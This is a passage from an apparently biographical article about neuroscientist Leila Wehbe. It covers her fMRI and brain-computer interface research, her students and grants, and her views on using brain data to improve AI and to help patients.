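The group also used the Natural Scenes Dataset to look for categories that earlier experiments had missed. In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled the 1,000 shared photographs by hand and looked for voxels that responded more to food than to anything else. In all eight people they found two strips of such voxels on the underside of the brain, one on each side of the fusiform face area. Of the thousands of other photographs each person had seen, the ones that activated these strips most were overwhelmingly of food.

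Food photographs tend to be colourful, so the team scanned four new people as they viewed 82 grey images of food on scrambled backgrounds. The regions appeared again in all four. Their position varied more between people than that of face or place regions, which may be why studies that averaged across people had often missed them. Two other groups found food regions in the original dataset at about the same time.

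It is less clear what the regions respond to. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that the regions respond to food as one kind of object that people pick up and use. The studies of the Natural Scenes Dataset did not report a region for tools, although some of the photographs contained scissors and cutlery. The grey-image experiment compared food with faces, bodies, houses and words, but not with tools.

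Any fixed set of photographs limits what researchers can find. BrainDiVE, which Andrew Luo, Margaret Henderson, Wehbe and Tarr introduced in 2023, instead generates new images designed to activate a chosen brain region, as Henderson and her co-authors explain in an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, Meenakshi Khosla and Wehbe trained a new network from scratch for each of four visual regions, using only the recorded brain activity as its target.

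### Learning from many people's brains

All these encoding models need hours of scanning from each person. Averaging data across people is a poor substitute because, as with the food regions, the same function can occupy a slightly different place in each brain. *Meta-Learning an In-Context Transformer Model of Human Higher Visual Cortex* (2025), which Wehbe and Tarr co-authored, proposes a way to use other people's data without assuming their brains line up.

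The method treats each voxel as a small problem: given some images and the voxel's responses to them, work out its response to any other image. An ordinary encoding model solves this with a new regression for every voxel. Here a transformer that has practised on voxels from many brains produces the answer directly:

ω = T(c₁, …, cₚ)

β̂ = x · ω

Each c combines the features of one example image with the voxel's response to it. The transformer T takes p such examples and produces a list of weights ω. The predicted response β̂ to a new image is the sum of its features x, weighted by ω. An ordinary encoding model uses the same weighted sum but gets its weights differently. T stays fixed for a new person, much as a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt without being retrained.

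The team first trained T on artificial voxels with made-up weights and added noise. It then varied the number of examples between 30 and 500, so that T would work with different amounts of data, and finally trained T on real recordings from three people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. It tested T on a fourth person, whose data it had not used in training. The table gives the share of variance explained, averaged over regions for faces, places, bodies, words and food, for two people who were each held out in turn.

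| Method | Images from the new person | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other people's brains | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Ridge regression | 100 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Ridge regression | 300 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| In-context transformer | 100 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Model fitted to the person's full data | 9,000 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

With 100 images, the transformer beat a regression fitted to 300. It scored about three-quarters as high as the model fitted to 9,000, which is impressive for so little data, though the paper's phrase "nearly matches" is generous. The averaged brains did better than the transformer only in food regions, with 0.14 and 0.18 against 0.12 and 0.13. That is odd, given how much the position of food regions varies.

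Random images worked better as examples than images chosen to suit a region. For a face region, a mixed set of photographs is more useful than 100 pictures of faces, presumably because the transformer also needs to learn which images the voxel doesn't respond to. The method also beat ridge regression on BOLD5000, which used different people and pictures and a weaker scanner. It was least successful in regions that respond to written words, perhaps because these depend on how each person learned to read.

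Nan, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since reversed the approach in *Meta-Learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding*, using a new person's brain activity to work out what that person is seeing. Tarr is an author of that paper, but Wehbe is not.

### Decoding movement

Joel Ye, one of Wehbe's doctoral students, has applied a similar idea to brain–computer interfaces, which let a person control a device through brain activity. According to the Krell Institute's *Joel Ye* page, the problem involves both decoding intended movements from the motor cortex and stimulating the brain to give useful sensations in return. Ye aims to make both more reliable and less dependent on large amounts of data from each user.

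Unlike fMRI, these recordings come from electrodes implanted in the cortex, which pick up the firing of nearby neurons, so two people's electrodes never record the same cells. *Neural Data Transformer 2* (2023), by Ye, Jennifer Collinger, Wehbe and Robert Gaunt, pretrains a transformer on such recordings from more than one setting, so that a decoder for a new setting does not have to be trained from scratch. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* followed in 2025, with Wehbe among its 21 authors.

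Ye's models also work in the opposite direction to the visual transformer, inferring a movement from brain activity rather than predicting brain activity from a picture. An interface's decoder has to produce the right movement, even if no one can interpret how it does so.

### Sound and picture in films

The visual transformer handles only still images, and most of what people see moves and comes with sound. In *Two Cortical Mechanisms for Natural Audiovisual Processing*, a conference poster presented in October, Pushpita and Wehbe (2026) used fMRI recordings of people watching Hollywood films. The recordings came from the Algonauts 2025 Challenge, a public contest to predict brain activity.

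Subha Nawer Pushpita and Wehbe built one encoding model from the soundtrack and another from the picture. The sound features came from Qwen2-Audio, which processes speech and other audio, and the picture features came from Qwen2.5-VL and VideoMAE. Pushpita and Wehbe tracked how well each encoding model predicted activity in a brain region from moment to moment, rather than scoring it over the whole recording as researchers usually do. They looked for long stretches in which one model did much better than the other or both did well.

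Some regions switched between following the sound and following the picture. These regions formed two bands, one around the visual cortex, including the precuneus and the angular gyrus, and one towards the front, along the side of the frontal lobes. Other regions followed both at once and formed a continuous line from the lateral occipital cortex into the temporal cortex.

Pushpita and Wehbe found that when a region switched between sight and hearing, the features of the sense it switched away from were as rich as usual, but the brain encoded them much less. This suggests that regions do not switch simply because the film has gone quiet or the picture has become dull. Pushpita and Wehbe also could not explain the switching by a region following whichever sense carries the subject matter it responds to most.

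They also asked people to rate the scenes. The raters confirmed that sound mattered more for understanding the scenes the method had marked as dominated by sound, and that the picture mattered more in those marked as dominated by the picture. The abstract doesn't give the number of raters or the rate of agreement, so it is hard to judge how strong this check is. In a further test, they trained a transformer to predict the recordings from sound and picture together, and its attention to each over time showed the same two patterns.

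Pushpita and Wehbe interpret the switching as the brain actively changing how much weight it gives to each sense. The raters' answers fit that interpretation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that viewers attend to whatever matters most in the scene. "Sound" includes dialogue, so some of the switching may be between following a conversation and watching an action. The poster is the only published account of the work so far, and it does not report effect sizes.

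## Posts, students, grants and public statements

Wehbe did the research on language models, vision and film as a faculty member at Carnegie Mellon, which she joined in about 2018. The date comes from Nancy Kanwisher's introduction to Wehbe's 2023 MIT talk, *Characterizing complex meaning in the human brain*. Kanwisher said that Carnegie Mellon had hired Wehbe back five years earlier, though she wasn't certain of the number.

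Kanwisher also described how they met. Wehbe, then an undergraduate in Beirut, had emailed Kanwisher to ask for a place in her laboratory. Kanwisher was travelling in Syria and offered to meet in Damascus if Wehbe could get there. They spent a day in the city, and Wehbe then interned at MIT.

### Posts

At Carnegie Mellon, Wehbe belonged to the Machine Learning Department and the Neuroscience Institute. The Computational Biology Department also listed her, and her former Carnegie Mellon homepage mentions an affiliation with the Department of Psychology. She was still an assistant professor in November 2023, when the university reported on BrainDiVE, the image-generating method she had worked on with Andrew Luo. A year later, Georgia Tech's *Neuro Next Seminar* (2024) announced her as an associate professor.

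Wehbe moved to Stanford in summer 2026 at the same rank, with a post in biomedical data science and neurology (adult neurology, according to her faculty page). Neurology is a clinical field, whereas her main posts at Carnegie Mellon were in computing and basic neuroscience. Much of what she has said since the move is about patients.

### Students and postdoctoral researchers

Most of Wehbe's doctoral students had a second adviser. Mariya Toneva's was Tom Mitchell, whose group Wehbe had belonged to as a student. Toneva wrote her thesis on connecting language in machines with language in the brain. According to Toneva's page, *Mariya Toneva*, she then went to Princeton to study how people use memories of past events to understand language. In September 2022 she joined the faculty of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Saarbrücken, where she leads a group on AI and neuroscience.

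Toneva has a European Research Council grant of nearly 1.5 million euros over five years to pursue an idea that she and Wehbe first tried in 2019, when they fine-tuned BERT on brain recordings. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems announced the grant in September 2025. In the project, named BrainAlign, Toneva plans to train language models so that their internal processing closely reflects brain recordings of people reading and listening to everyday language. The institute supports the project by arguing that making models ever larger takes unrealistic amounts of data, computing power and energy. The 2019 experiment did not clearly make BERT better at language tasks, so it is still unclear whether brain data can replace any of that scale.

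Michael Tarr was the second adviser for the students who worked on vision. Aria Wang, who modelled how the brain processes images and their meaning, is now a research scientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, according to Wang's own page, *Aria Wang*. Andrew Luo, who works on visual perception and image-generating models, finished his doctorate in 2024. He is an assistant professor of psychology at the University of Hong Kong and a member of its data science institute, according to the university's page, *Prof Andrew LUO*.

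Margaret Henderson worked under Wehbe and Tarr as a postdoctoral researcher from 2021 to 2024, according to Henderson's 2024 CV. She then became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, in psychology and the Neuroscience Institute. She studies how people's visual perception reflects the structure of their surroundings and adapts to their goals.

Jennifer Williams names only Wehbe as her adviser. Her doctoral research covered how healthy and diseased brains process language, images and surroundings from everyday life, and she shared first authorship with Toneva on the 2022 method for comparing two brain regions. In April 2023 she joined CVS Health, an American pharmacy and health insurance company, where she is a senior machine learning scientist.

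Two of Wehbe's students were still at Carnegie Mellon in 2025. The university's *Ph.D. Students* page lists Joel Ye under Robert Gaunt and Wehbe, and Subha Pushpita under Wehbe alone. Ye works on brain–computer interfaces, and Pushpita studies sound and picture in films. According to the Krell Institute, Ye did a placement at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2024, where he studied how well pretrained models of neural data generalise.

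James Fodor came to Carnegie Mellon after doing his own reanalysis of brain alignment and has worked with Wehbe on which features of language account for that alignment. Wehbe and the psychologist Brad Mahon also mentored Julien Dirani, a postdoctoral fellow at Carnegie Mellon who studies how the brain stores and retrieves meaning across the senses.

Wehbe also co-supervises a postdoctoral fellow who works on brain-aligned large language models at SIMEXP, a brain imaging laboratory in Montreal. The recordings of people watching *Hidden Figures* in her 2022 papers came from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling, also in Montreal, which plans to scan six people for hundreds of hours each. She co-authored a 2022 conference abstract about the project's new datasets. For one of these, the participants read chapter 9 of the first Harry Potter book, the chapter she had used for her doctorate.

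### Grants and awards

Wehbe's main awards pay for future research, so they are grants more than prizes, though two are also honours. She received $600,000 through the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, the foundation's most prestigious for young faculty, according to Papakie and Aupperlee (2023) in *SCS Researchers Receive More Than $1M in NSF CAREER Awards*.

Most imaging experiments isolate one aspect of language, such as grammar. Wehbe proposed to study what each brain region processes, how information flows between regions, and how language regions work with regions for vision and social reasoning. Papakie and Aupperlee give watching television and having a conversation as examples of situations she would model.

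Google gave Wehbe a Faculty Research Award in its 2018 round. It also chose two other researchers in computational neuroscience, Leyla Isik of Johns Hopkins University and Marc Howard of Boston University. Carnegie Mellon announced the award the following March, in Iriondo's *Leila Wehbe Wins Google Faculty Research Award 2018* (2019).

Wehbe's largest grant with published figures comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Neurotree, a database of academic careers, lists her and Alexander Huth, who also builds encoding models of language, as investigators on it. According to NIH RepORTER's *CRCNS* record, the University of Texas at Austin received $389,252 in the 2021 financial year. The project was due to run from August 2021 to May 2026. ConductScience, a website that republishes NIH data, lists $368,100 for 2024 and $365,800 for 2025. These sums cover the whole project, so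 Wehbe's share is smaller.

Huth and Wehbe proposed training neural networks directly on brain responses, so that the networks would have to learn how the brain combines words. Researchers who use language models to study the brain usually train a model on text and then test whether it predicts brain activity. Huth and Wehbe called this a "guess-and-check cycle" that might never arrive at the computations people perform.

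Language models need far more text than anyone reads in a scanner, so Huth and Wehbe planned to collect fMRI and MEG recordings for about one million words, nearly 200 times the length of the Harry Potter chapter. They also planned to create benchmarks for comparing models, test existing theories of how the brain combines words, and use information from different brain areas to help solve language tasks.

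A smaller NIH grant provided $234,200 in 2024 and $194,500 in 2025. Its title refers to archived developmental data, and on her former homepage Wehbe describes the aim as using machine learning to model depression. The homepage also lists an award from the Human Frontier Science Program, an international funder of life sciences research, for work on how language develops in the brain early in life.

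### Whether brain data can improve AI

In 2021, Wehbe helped organise a workshop called *How Can Findings About The Brain Improve AI Systems?* at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. She also gave an interview for the book *Artificial Intelligence: Teaching Machines to Think Like People*. She set out her own thinking most fully in the 2023 talk at MIT.

Wehbe began with an optimistic and a pessimistic view of training models on brain activity. In the optimistic view, the brain is the only system that understands language, so a model trained on its activity might pick up clues about how to do it. In the pessimistic view, two systems can solve the same problem in different ways, as birds and aeroplanes do with flight, so copying the brain may not help.

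Wehbe described her approach, training an algorithm to predict brain activity, as a bet. To predict brain activity perfectly, an algorithm would have to predict what happens in the brain when a listener is surprised, hears a metaphor or draws an inference. She argued that it could do this only if it in some sense understood the language, so the training might teach it the brain's rules. She expected such a model to struggle to beat GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, but thought it might be more efficient, more accurate in particular situations, or better at handling new situations.

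The weak point is the word "perfectly". fMRI and MEG record only a coarse and noisy part of brain activity, and Feghhi and colleagues later showed how well a model can predict these recordings from features as simple as sentence length. A model could therefore improve its score substantially without understanding more.

Wehbe's first piece of evidence was the 2019 experiment with BERT, in which giving every word equal attention in some early layers improved predictions of brain activity. She told the audience that the change also improved performance on eight of 13 grammar tests and left the rest the same. The published results were weaker, with no single altered version beating the original on more than four tests. She did call the experiment simple and a proof of concept.

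Someone in the audience asked why the brain was needed, since researchers who already have several altered models can test them directly on language tasks. Wehbe agreed that using brain data saved no computing, but said that her team would never have thought of the change without the odd result in that data. On this account, brain recordings are useful as a source of ideas, which is a more modest claim than that training on them improves models. She said that fine-tuning BERT on recordings had not yet produced a better AI model and called the outcome inconclusive.

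Wehbe was more confident about vision, where she and Meenakshi Khosla had trained networks from scratch to predict activity in four brain regions. The network for the fusiform face area was much better than the other three at identifying faces, and the network for the retrosplenial cortex, which responds to places, was the best at classifying the layout of rooms. Wehbe said that the approach had worked here, but that the networks did not match the best existing systems. The comparison shows that activity in each region contains information useful for a particular task, but not that brain data adds anything to ordinary training.

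Wehbe and Khosla worried that the face area might simply be supplying labels, with high responses to faces and low responses to anything else. In a further test, they removed every photograph with a face and trained the network again, and it still came to respond most strongly to faces. The region's responses to other objects must have contained enough information about face-like shapes for the network to learn this preference.

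### Patients and a brain foundation model

In her 2026 interview with the Stanford Department of Biomedical Data Science, Wehbe spoke more about medicine than about improving AI. She said that people increasingly compare themselves with machines as AI becomes pervasive. She wants to know how people represent the world, make meaning from what they perceive and turn it into action, and how similar this is to how machines operate. She also wants to know what happens when stroke, epilepsy or another condition disrupts this process. She did not discuss AI risk or governance in the interview or in the MIT talk.

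Wehbe spends much of the interview discussing what she calls a brain foundation model. AI developers train a foundation model on very large and varied data so that it can serve many purposes. Wehbe's version would learn from the brain activity of many people doing many tasks. It would give doctors and researchers a strong starting estimate of how a new person's brain works, which they could adjust with a small amount of that person's data. She thinks this could be especially useful for patients who cannot spend long in a scanner or complete many experimental tasks.

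The idea addresses a recurring problem in her work. She explained in her summary for the Georgia Tech seminar that brain data are expensive to collect and hard to combine across people. In a 2021 paper, she, Srinivas Ravishankar and Toneva used similarities among eight readers' MEG recordings to reduce the noise in each person's data. The visual transformer she developed with Tarr and others could predict a new person's responses from a small set of example images.

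That result came from healthy volunteers looking at photographs. Patients are a harder case because a stroke may change the brain in ways that don't appear in the training data. The starting estimate could then be least reliable around the injury, where doctors would most need it. Wehbe presents the medical uses as hopes. She would like to map where and how a person's brain represents information, identify what differs after a stroke, and use this to guide that person's treatment. Few people have a detailed brain scan before a stroke, so researchers would often have to estimate what the healthy brain had been like, and a foundation model might also help with that.

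Wehbe also hopes to improve speech neuroprostheses, which use electrodes in the brain to work out what a paralysed person is trying to say and then speak for them. Current systems often read signals from the motor cortex to identify the sound the person intends to make. She wants the devices to adapt better to each user and take context into account. She suggests that her research on how the brain focuses on the most relevant information, such as the dialogue or the picture in a film, could eventually help.

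Three years earlier, at MIT, she had pointed out a possible difficulty for speech devices. In her work with Toneva and Mitchell, the combined meaning of several words was detectable in fMRI but not in MEG. fMRI is too slow and impractical for a speech device, so engineers would probably use electrical signals, which share some properties with MEG. If those signals also lack the combined meaning, a device might not be able to decode it. Implanted electrodes may avoid the problem because they can record nearby neurons directly.
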